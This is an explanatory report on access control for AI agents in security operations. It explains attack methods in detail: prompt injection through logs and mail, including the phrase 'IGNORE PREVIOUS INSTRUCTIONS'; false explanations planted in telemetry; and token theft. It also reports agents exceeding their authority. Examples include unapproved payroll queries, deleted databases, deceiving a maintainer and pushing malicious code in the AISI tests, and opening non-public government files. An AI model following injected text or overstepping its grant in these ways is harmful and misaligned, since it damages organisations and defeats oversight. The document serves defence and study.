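# Access control for AI agents in security operations: roles, mediating layers and the case against direct access

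## Security operations centres and the agents that work in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Software vendors now sell these centres AI agents, meaning language models that run in a loop with tools and choose their own next steps towards a goal. To investigate a suspicious login, an agent has to read logs and often email. To stop an intruder, it needs the power to disable an account or disconnect a computer from the network.

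Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which system. It was developed for employees and ordinary programs, and an agent is not quite either. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), employees use judgement and ask for help when a task falls outside their job, while conventional software quickly carries out steps its developers set. Agents work as fast as software, but they interpret new information, choose their own tools and take actions their developers may not have foreseen.

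### From detection to response

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a SOC into three phases: detection, analysis and response. One example of an alert that starts this work is "Account compromised following a password-spray attack", which Microsoft lists among those its triage agent can handle. In a password spray, the attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. Suppose the attacker gets into the account of an employee in the finance department and promptly adds a rule to her mailbox that hides replies about invoices.

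Each of those login attempts leaves a record in the identity system, the directory and login service that manages an organisation's accounts and what each may do. The records go to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines this as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data, using rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity. A run of failures across many accounts followed by a single success matches a rule, and the SIEM raises an alert. However, the SIEM can only detect activity that appears in the logs it receives. In the Directorate's example, an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers has a blind spot at the other two. An agent that searches the same SIEM will have the same blind spot.

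Analysis starts with triage, in which a junior (tier 1) analyst judges whether the alert is real and how serious it is, and passes hard cases to tier 2 for a full investigation. More senior staff hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed, or run the centre. For the finance employee's account, the analyst would look at recent logins, the new mailbox rule and her laptop. The laptop's history is stored in an EDR (endpoint detection and response) tool, which records what programs do on each machine and can isolate a machine from the network. XDR (extended detection and response) combines that record with data from other sources, such as mail, identity and cloud systems.

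Response means containing the attack, removing the attacker and restoring what the attack damaged. Microsoft's incident guide gives disabling compromised users, isolating affected devices and blocking hostile internet addresses as examples of containment. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can take such actions automatically by running a playbook, a predefined set of actions for a particular kind of event. The risk of automated response going wrong predates AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack, isolate the affected system and disrupt the service it provides. It considers these platforms unsuitable for most organisations that lack an experienced security team or an established SIEM.

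### Why SOCs want agents

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) write in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* that most alerts are false alarms or trivial. Security teams are partly responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that they tend to collect too much data, which makes good filters harder to write. It also observes that analysts who face many false positives start to miss real attacks or reach them late.

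Hiring more analysts is difficult. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide. The wide range shows that these estimates are rough, and they cover the whole profession rather than SOCs alone, but even the low end suggests that few centres can hire enough analysts.

Speed is the other attraction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a finding from Google's *M-Trends 2026* that the time between a first intrusion and the handover of access to a second attacker has fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years. This is a weaker argument for agents than it looks, because Google's own triage agent takes far longer than 22 seconds. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* explains that, by default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert to include late-arriving events, and then takes about a minute on average. That may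 well still be faster than a human queue. Google also told the press that the agent had processed more than 5 million alerts in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many of the verdicts were right.

### What an agent adds to a playbook

A playbook for password sprays might disable any account that shows a successful login after a run of failures. This fails when the account's owner is just travelling, or when a log needed for the next step is missing. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* identifies new situations, failed steps and missing information as the weak points of fixed automation.

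An agent can gather information itself. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before choosing the next one. In Google's product, the agent begins an investigation with a quick assessment and may stop there if the risk looks low. Otherwise, it checks internet addresses and file hashes against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and then plans further searches based on what it has found.

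This flexibility makes access control harder. Someone who reads a playbook can list every permission it needs, because every step is written down. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can list its permissions in the same way, and it is tempting to grant every permission it might conceivably need.

The two kinds of automation also combine. In Google's arrangement, a playbook can call the agent, wait for a verdict and a confidence level, and branch on the answer. A confident "false positive" can close the alert, a less confident one can go to an analyst, and a "true positive" can lead to a step such as "Isolate Host" or "Block User". The agent's verdict can trigger isolation even though only the playbook needs permission to isolate a host, so an audit of the agent's permissions alone would badly understate what it can cause.

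### Assistants that summarise, agents that draft, agents that act

Products sold as "AI for the SOC" differ greatly in what they can do to a system. As Nie and colleagues note, an agent that summarises alerts has a different safety profile from one that changes access policies. Three deployments are worth distinguishing.

A summarising assistant reads evidence and writes text for a person. Microsoft's *Email summary powered by Security Copilot on the email entity page* (April 2026), a customer notice, announced such a feature for Defender, the company's security suite. The feature summarises what Defender has detected about an email, including its links and attachments. A wrong summary can mislead an analyst, but the assistant changes nothing itself.

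Systems at the next level draft actions and leave the decision to an analyst. In Microsoft Defender, guided responses appear as cards beside an incident. Each card recommends a step, such as containing the incident or repairing a device or account, and gives the reason. The analyst reviews the recommendation and clicks to apply it. Buttons for actions the analyst lacks permission to take are greyed out, so the draft doesn't extend the analyst's permissions.

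Other agents take action, and they vary widely. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts whenever a relevant alert appears and classifies it without step-by-step human input. If it finds a false alarm, it resolves the alert. If it finds a real attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Its coverage of identity alerts, including those for password spray attacks, is still in preview. The agent changes only the state of alerts, but an attacker would benefit if it closed an alert about their attack.

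Other vendors go further. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX* (2025), an administrator guide last revised in April 2026, describes agents that plan and execute complex workflows under permissions management. In Cortex XSIAM, also from Palo Alto Networks, a rule can start an agent that the company says runs autonomously and asks a person only to approve sensitive actions. This feature is in preview and off by default, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Create an automation rule*. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage agents* explains how customers can mark a built-in action as sensitive or non-sensitive. CrowdStrike lets customers set the level of autonomy for each workflow, from human approval up to fully autonomous execution. Depending on its configuration, the same product can therefore draft actions in one company and carry them out in another.

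### Logins, tokens and tool calls

In security engineering, a principal is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. A permission is a rule that allows a stated operation on a stated resource, such as reading a mailbox. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. The intruder in the finance employee's account passed authentication by typing the correct password, but nobody had authorised him to be there. OpenAI makes a similar point about agents, which may hold a valid credential for a system without having authority for everything they could do in it.

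A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Backup jobs and monitoring tools log in this way, often with a password or key that stays valid for months, and the account has no daily human user who might notice something odd. An agent can run under a service account, an identity made specially for agents, or an ordinary user account. Microsoft lets its customers create a new agent identity, which it recommends, or use an existing user account, whose access the agent then inherits. For the user account, it suggests a long expiry date, because the agent stops when its login expires. OpenAI tells companies to avoid long-lived credentials for agents altogether. Both recommendations are sensible, but they conflict, because an agent that must watch alerts around the clock needs access that doesn't expire, and such access is also more useful to a thief.

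An access token eases this somewhat. It is a piece of data that an identity system issues after a login and a program sends with each request in place of the password. A token normally has an expiry time and a scope, which limits what it can be used for. Anyone who holds the common kind of token can use it, so a stolen one works until it expires or someone revokes it.

An agent can act only through tool calls, because a language model only produces text. To disable an account, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the account. The software around the model, called the harness, picks out this request, runs it with a token or other credential, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Because a tool call is only a request until other software executes it, a control can intervene before then.

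The text that comes back to the agent is itself a danger. In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. This works because a model receives its orders and its evidence as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. SOCs are unusually exposed because attackers write part of the evidence. Koutidis and colleagues describe web requests and login records that contain commands for the model, such as a failed login followed by "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". The attacker in the finance employee's mailbox can do this even more easily, by leaving a message there and waiting for the agent to investigate.

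### The running example

The examples from here on use the invented case of the finance employee. Her company's SOC uses an agent that takes actions and runs under its own service account. When the password-spray alert arrives, the agent starts with the following access.

| System | What the agent can read | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| SIEM | The alert and all collected logs | The alert's classification and status |
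| Mail system | Messages, attachments and mailbox rules | Nothing |
| Identity system | Accounts, roles, group memberships and recent logins | Whether an account is active: the agent can disable it |
| EDR tool | Programs, files and network connections on a laptop | Whether a laptop is on the network: the agent can isolate it |

The agent has no tools for sending or deleting mail, resetting passwords, assigning roles or creating accounts. It also cannot re-enable an account or reconnect a laptop, so an analyst has to undo its mistakes. Each entry in the table covers every employee and every laptop in the company, because nobody has yet narrowed the access to the current case. The company also starts with direct access, meaning that an agent's actions take effect on a system without an independent check.

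Some products require less than this. To triage identity alerts, Microsoft's triage agent needs permission only to read security data and manage alerts. It needs to read the content of emails only if the customer also wants it to triage reported phishing, and its list of required permissions includes none for disabling accounts. But at least one company sells the combination. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* lists one agent that searches mailboxes and contains email threats, and another that handles the life cycle of employee identities and real-time containment on endpoints. Agents that users build get the same permissions as their makers or fewer, so an analyst who can isolate laptops can have an agent that does the same.

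The table lists tools, but the credentials behind them may allow more. The agent's tool can only disable accounts, but if the service account has permission in the identity system to edit accounts in general, the token that the tool uses allows much more than that.

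## Why an agent with administrative access becomes a target

The finance employee's company gave its agent a service account because the agent needs to work in four systems. To get the same access, an intruder would normally have to steal an administrator's password, get past a second login check and learn his way around the identity system. If the agent follows instructions he has planted in a message, he can skip these steps.

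An agent that investigates and responds to security incidents needs credentials for many systems, or a way to get them on request. It also has to read text that attackers can write, because that text is often the evidence. It acts within seconds or minutes, under an identity that other systems trust and analysts expect to see in the logs. An attacker who controls the agent's decisions can therefore use its credentials without ever holding them, which is worth about as much as having an administrator's account.

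Moving an agent's credentials to a credential broker removes only part of the risk. The broker is a service that holds passwords and tokens and uses or issues them for the agent, so the agent never holds lasting ones and a thief can steal little from it. But a manipulated agent can still ask the broker for any token it could get in its normal work.

Unlike a human administrator, the company's agent can't create accounts or reset passwords, so an intruder who wants a permanent foothold would still prefer an administrator's login. But the agent can close alerts about the intrusion, so an intruder who wants to go unnoticed might prefer to use it.

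### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI suggests three measures for judging how much harm an agent could do. The reachable surface is everything within the agent's reach: the systems and data it can open, what it can do with them, and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after all enforced controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

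The company's agent has a large reachable surface. It covers all four systems, for every employee and laptop, and three actions: changing an alert's status, disabling an account and isolating a laptop. The agent has no tool that sends anything outside the company. The surface also includes anything else the service account's token permits, because anyone who steals the token could do it.

Because the company lets the agent act directly, few controls limit it, and its blast radius is nearly as large as its reach. No step requires a second decision, so a manipulated agent could disable every account in the company, including those of the analysts who would have to re-enable the others. Unless the company keeps an emergency account that the agent can't disable, nobody could log in to start the recovery.

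Now suppose an analyst must approve each request to disable an account. The agent can still make that request for anyone, so its reachable surface is about the same. The worst it can do without approval is isolate every laptop and close every alert, which is still bad, but people can still log in.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions does not limit what the agent can read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Human approval of each reply limits what the agent can disclose in replies, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may still disclose them by another permitted route.

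### Seven permissions, twelve paths

Because the agent can both read mail and disable accounts, a message in a mailbox can lead to a disabled account. The company's security team could miss this risk if it reviewed the agent's seven permissions (four to read sources and three to take actions) one at a time, since each looks reasonable by itself. Reading mail changes nothing, and the company wants the agent to be able to disable accounts during an attack.

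Any of the four sources can influence any of the three actions, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 paths from data to effect. The team reviewed seven permissions and approved twelve paths. An outsider could plausibly get text into all four sources:

| Source the agent reads | Text that an outsider could put there |
|---|---|
| SIEM | A made-up user name in a failed login |
| Mail system | A message or attachment or, with a stolen login, the name of a mailbox rule |
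| Identity system | Profile details that users can edit, once the intruder has logged in as one of them |
| EDR tool | The name of a file or program on a laptop |

The intruder in the finance employee's account would probably prefer the path from mail to alert status, because it could make the alert about his own login disappear. The count also leaves out longer chains, such as a message that leads the agent to search a log where he has planted something else.

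The number of paths grows faster than the number of permissions. If the company gives the agent one more tool, for emailing employees to ask whether a login was theirs, the team's list of permissions to review grows from seven to eight, while the number of paths grows from twelve to sixteen. All four new paths could carry company data to an outside address. OpenAI singles out this pairing of sensitive data with external sending, and tells companies to test combinations of capabilities as well as each capability alone.

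*GitInject* (2026), a study of agents that help to build and test software, uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The company's agent has two of these, and the email tool would give it the third. The trifecta is a good test for the risk of data theft, but it misses sabotage and concealment, because an intruder who wants an alert closed or a rival's laptop cut off doesn't need to get any data out.

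### The confused deputy

Security engineers have known the underlying problem for decades. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

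The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

The customer had no right to access that file, and the code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers created it. In Hardy's explanation, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, but could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which someone else can trick into misusing its legitimate privileges.

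Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Customers had good reasons to write to other directories, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new file appeared. The engineers let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not pass one for the billing file because he would not have one.

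An intruder in the finance employee's mailbox can't close an alert or disable a colleague's account himself, but the agent can. He could use a message to get the agent to do it, much as the customer used a file name with the compiler.

Insiders can exploit a confused deputy as well. Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, gives an example in an article contributed to The Hacker News. A new employee with deliberately limited access asks the marketing team's shared agent why customers are leaving and gets detailed records that he could not have opened himself. The log attributes the access to the agent. In the same way, a junior analyst could learn what is in the chief executive's mail by asking a SOC agent to summarise it.

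The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends thinking about prompt injection in these terms. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, so the NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that nobody may ever be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

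According to The Record, a security news site, the traditional ways of fixing a confused deputy don't apply to language models. That seems right about the model itself but too strong about the system around it. If the agent had a capability only for the finance employee's account, the intruder's message might still mislead it, but no wording could make it disable the chief executive's account. Limiting the agent this way is close to the NCSC's advice to reduce the risk and the impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

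### Logs that attackers help to write

Security logs are an unusually risky input for an agent with administrative access because an outsider can put text into them without breaking into the company's systems, just by attempting a login that fails. Triage increases the risk because the agent skips ordinary events and reads suspicious ones closely. An attacker can also choose when the agent reads the text by triggering an alert.

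In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues measured how well this works on AIOps agents, which maintain servers rather than hunt intruders. When something breaks, such an agent reads the telemetry, finds a cause, and recommends or carries out a repair. Telemetry consists of logs, metrics (measurements over time, such as error rates) and traces, which follow a request through the parts of a system.

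The attacker in the study has no login and no inside knowledge. He first looks for requests to the target's public website or interface that cause errors, because applications often log an error together with what the visitor sent. He then sends many such requests containing text that gives a false cause for the errors and proposes a harmful repair. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent, and the agent reads the false explanation in the telemetry.

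The researchers tested two types of agent, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents managed three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. In each trial, the attacker wanted the agent to choose one of three harmful repairs: installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. A separate model judged whether the agent's answer matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked about 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors.

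The team also replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injection texts and tried each one three times on the easiest target. Surprisingly, none of them worked. In just over half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious, and in most of the others it ignored the text. The models seemed fairly good at spotting text that tried to take over their task. A false explanation instead offers an answer to the question the agent is already working on, and it also got past several filters for injected text.

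The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one demonstration, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had never supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. An analyst reviewing that report would see correct details about the company's own systems and might well approve the repair.

The 90% figure probably overstates the danger to a current, well-run deployment. The applications had no real faults, so the attacker's own traffic was the only true cause the agent could find. In the main experiment, nothing screened the telemetry before the agents read it. Both models are also old now, and the attack succeeded less often with the newer one, GPT-4.1 (84% of trials), than with GPT-4o (96%). But an attacker can try more than once. If the attack worked on a better model only one time in ten, 22 independent attempts would still have a 90% chance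 of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Real attempts would not be fully independent, and somebody might notice them, but a low success rate per attempt should not reassure a SOC much.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes user-supplied text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Telemetry mostly follows fixed templates, so software can find the text that came from users. That text seldom helps explain why a server failed. In their tests, the defence blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

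A SOC can't simply copy this. To judge whether the new rule in the finance employee's mailbox is malicious, a person or program has to read the rule, which the intruder wrote. The same is true of a phishing email or a suspicious command on a laptop. Stripping out user-supplied text would protect the agent only by hiding part of the evidence.

### Stolen tokens and hijacked agents

A theft in August 2025 showed that an AI product's credentials are valuable to attackers even if nobody touches the model. Drift is a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to other services, such as their Salesforce customer records, through OAuth, a standard that lets one application access another with a token instead of a password. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott, reports that Salesloft confirmed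 intruders accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, according to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and other credentials, so one set of stolen credentials gave them a way to find more. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began.

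The thieves also used tokens from Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace mail accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, they could reach only accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. The service account in the running example has no such limit, so anyone who stole its token could read everyone's mail.

In other cases, researchers showed that the weak point was the model's response to text. Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and mail. An email from outside could make Copilot retrieve internal data and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe, without the recipient clicking on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the flaw as a combination of an outsider's email, access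 to company content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known use against customers.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. The data was sent from the provider's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's endpoint records, and an EDR tool could miss it completely. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

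The agent in the GitLost case, from July 2026, works more like a SOC agent because it starts when a report arrives. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its Agentic Workflows feature can run an agent when someone posts an issue, typically a bug report or a request. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security, who had no login to the target organisation, obtained private data by posting a single crafted issue in a public repository. The agent read a private repository and published its contents in a public comment.

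Accounts of the leak differ on where the fault lies. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers say no code change can fix the flaw. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) stresses that the workflow was misconfigured. Both can be true, because an agent misled by the GitHub issue could not have leaked the private repository without permission to read it.

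The security firm Forever Security claims to have caught a real attempt of this kind. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm found a file of instructions for coding agents in a customer's downloads folder. The text looked like engineering notes but directed the agent to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage and later reproduced it with two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. This is the vendor's own account, and the firm could not establish how the file reached the folder.

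### What playbooks and service accounts already had

None of these cases involved a SOC agent, and an experienced administrator may find much of the argument familiar. Playbooks could isolate computers before anyone connected a language model to them, and ordinary programs have long run under service accounts with wide access. Any danger from such access therefore predates agents, so one might ask why they deserve special attention.

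Much of the objection is correct. Anyone who steals a SOAR platform's credentials can isolate every laptop that the platform can. The Drift thieves would have obtained the same data from any marketing tool that held the same tokens, with or without a language model. Attackers were planting false log entries to mislead investigators before agents began reading logs. A playbook can also run as fast as an agent.

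Replacing a playbook with an agent lets text influence which action the software takes. An intruder can abuse the playbook for password sprays by causing a successful login after a run of failures, but it will take only the one action its author chose, against one account. A persuasive story in a log entry doesn't affect the playbook, which only compares fields with fixed values. If an agent reads the same entry, the story may affect which of its three actions it takes, and against whom.

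OpenAI illustrates this difference with an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering into a contract. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. No attacker is involved in this example, and ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports several incidents in 2026 in which agents overstepped without one. But an attacker can exploit the same flexibility by giving the agent a reason to overstep.

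*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* notes that attackers often need no coding skills, access or stolen credentials for such an attack. A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by correcting the code that confused it, but a language model has no equivalent line of code to correct.

Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom accept part of the case for older tools. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, because some may carry less risk than agents. A playbook can handle a repetitive task such as disabling an account after an obvious break-in, but working out what the intruder wanted with the finance employee's mailbox requires reading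 what he left there.

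## What it means for an agent to exceed its authority

To investigate the finance employee's account, the company's agent has to read her mail. It could read the chief executive's mail with the same tool and permission, and the mail system would treat both as normal access. Only the employee's mail is relevant to the alert, but the agent's list of permissions doesn't show that.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, provides most of the vocabulary for describing the difference. Authority is the range of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. A permission covers only one operation. A task grant lends part of a user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation by the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive action or widens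 the grant.

### Ability, permission, grant and approval

An agent exceeds its authority when it accesses something or causes an effect that its task grant does not cover and that nobody entitled to do so has approved. Under this definition, an agent can exceed its authority without breaking any access rule.

Suppose the grant for the password-spray alert authorizes the agent to investigate the login to the finance employee's account and, if it finds an intruder there, to disable the account and isolate her laptop.

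| Possible action | Is the agent able to do it? | Do its permissions allow it? | Does the grant cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the finance employee's mailbox rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the chief executive's mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable a second account that the same intruder has entered | Yes | Yes | No, so an analyst must approve it |
| Open personnel files through a security hole in a server | Perhaps | No | No |

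Only the attempt to access the personnel files breaks an access rule. If the agent read the chief executive's mail, every system involved would be working as its administrators configured it.

The second account is a harder case because minutes matter and an analyst would almost certainly say yes. The agent still should not treat her likely approval as actual approval. If it did, its guess would determine what it may do, and an intruder who can plant text in the evidence can influence that guess. The company can avoid the problem by extending the grant in advance to any account the same intruder enters. Otherwise the agent should ask, though it can use its guess to decide when a question is worth an analyst's time.

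A grant also has limits that its wording may not mention. A grant lends part of someone's authority, so nobody can grant authority they don't have. A junior analyst who isn't allowed to read the chief executive's mail can't authorise an agent to read it. Authority for one step also doesn't carry over to the next. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document doesn't necessarily include authority to send it to anyone.

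An agent's authority can also expire while it is working. For example, an agent may request that an account be disabled because of an alert, and an analyst may close the alert as a false alarm while the request is still in a queue. The agent had authority when it made the request, but that authority has ended by the time the request takes effect.

### The payroll query and the subscription

*When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes an "AI analyst" at a large financial services firm. It could search logs, summarise alerts, draft tickets and suggest playbook actions. An audit later found that, during a phishing investigation, it had queried HR and payroll data to "gather full employee context", although nobody had approved that scope.

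In his SecureWorld article, Patel doesn't name the firm, cite the audit or explain how he learned of it. Outsiders can't check the story, so it is best treated as an anecdote, but it is plausible and makes a good test of the definition.

On the facts as Patel gives them, the agent exceeded its authority, even though it only read data. It was able to run the salary query, and apparently no system blocked it. It is less clear whether the grant covered the query, because Patel blames a vague prompt as well as overly broad access. An instruction to investigate an employee's phishing email could be read to include learning everything about the employee. But salaries rarely help to decide whether an email is phishing, and an analyst who isn't entitled to see them couldn't have authorized the agent to see them.

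If the phishing email had instead tried to redirect an employee's salary to another bank account, the agent would have good reason to check whether her bank details had changed, but still no reason to look up her colleagues' pay. A permission that grants or denies access to the whole payroll database can't allow the first lookup and block the second.

OpenAI's invoice agent, which tries to renew a subscription before it lapses, is a harder case because a manager might well have agreed to the renewal. OpenAI argues that permission from each component to make the payment does not mean the organisation has authorised the business commitment. In its view, that depends on whether the renewal is part of the task the agent received.

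Someone with the power to bind the company should decide whether to renew the subscription, because renewal is a new contract. Renewing it arguably serves the agent's task, since the subscription keeps invoices moving, but an agent that may do whatever serves its task is limited only by its own judgement of what helps. Asking would cause little disruption, because the subscription has not lapsed yet. OpenAI's solution is to let the agent process routine invoices and require it to refer new commitments to a person.

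### Four causes of overreach

It matters why an agent oversteps, because a control that stops one kind of overreach can miss another.

Sometimes a person gives the agent too much authority, as in the payroll query. The company in the running example could make the same mistake by telling its agent to read "any mail that may be relevant". If someone with the necessary authority wrote that grant, the agent could read the chief executive's mail without strictly exceeding its authority, and the fault would be the company's. A check that compares each action with the grant would allow this. To catch the mistake in advance, someone has to compare the grant and the permissions with what the task requires. Otherwise an auditor may find it later, as in Patel's story.

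An outsider can also manipulate the agent into becoming a confused deputy. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software component and turn off a security test. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions is a weak defence. A rule in the repository that rejects unapproved components works better, because it applies whatever the agent has read. A grant that lets the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code also works better. A human reviewer may catch the change too, unless the same instructions mislead the reviewer.

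In other cases the agent makes a mistake about the target or the action. For example, it may disable the wrong employee's account because two employees share a name. If its permissions covered only the account in the alert, the identity system would block the action. That restriction wouldn't help if the agent disabled the account in the alert after mistaking an employee's holiday login for an intruder's. The agent would be wrong but, on a reasonable reading of the grant, within its authority. The company would need a second opinion before the action or a quick way to reverse it.

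Mistakes of this kind may already be causing damage in ordinary use. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, cites reports from multiple developers that the model deleted files and whole databases without authorisation. The entry attributes the deletions to how the model interpreted instructions and permissions. However, its summary is AI-generated, and the reports alone don't rule out other causes. Backups and a confirmation step before deletion would limit the damage whatever the cause.

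Finally, an agent may work around a limit to finish its task, looking for another way to get the same result after a system refuses its request. A narrower grant does little by itself, because the agent is already acting outside the grant it has. The target system or the network has to enforce the limit. Monitoring can also help, since an agent that keeps trying after several refusals leaves a trail that an analyst could notice before the agent succeeds.

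### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The best-documented cases of agents exceeding their authority with no attacker involved come from 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in July in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

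In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

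AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools. Their task was to solve the challenge on the simulated network. Nobody had explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. But neither the missing instruction nor the misconfigured prompt gave the agents authority over the open-source project. AISI didn't own the project, so it couldn't have authorised anyone to tamper with it.

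The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is not a reliable estimate of how often agents exceed their authority. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI can't yet say when the agent was aware that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, some of its actions were due to a mistake about the target.

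### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had already exceeded its authority in June, although the public learned of it only in September. Researchers use the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, for aggregated data. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent had the harmless research task of finding government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had difficulty getting the figures, it opened non-public files on the portal.

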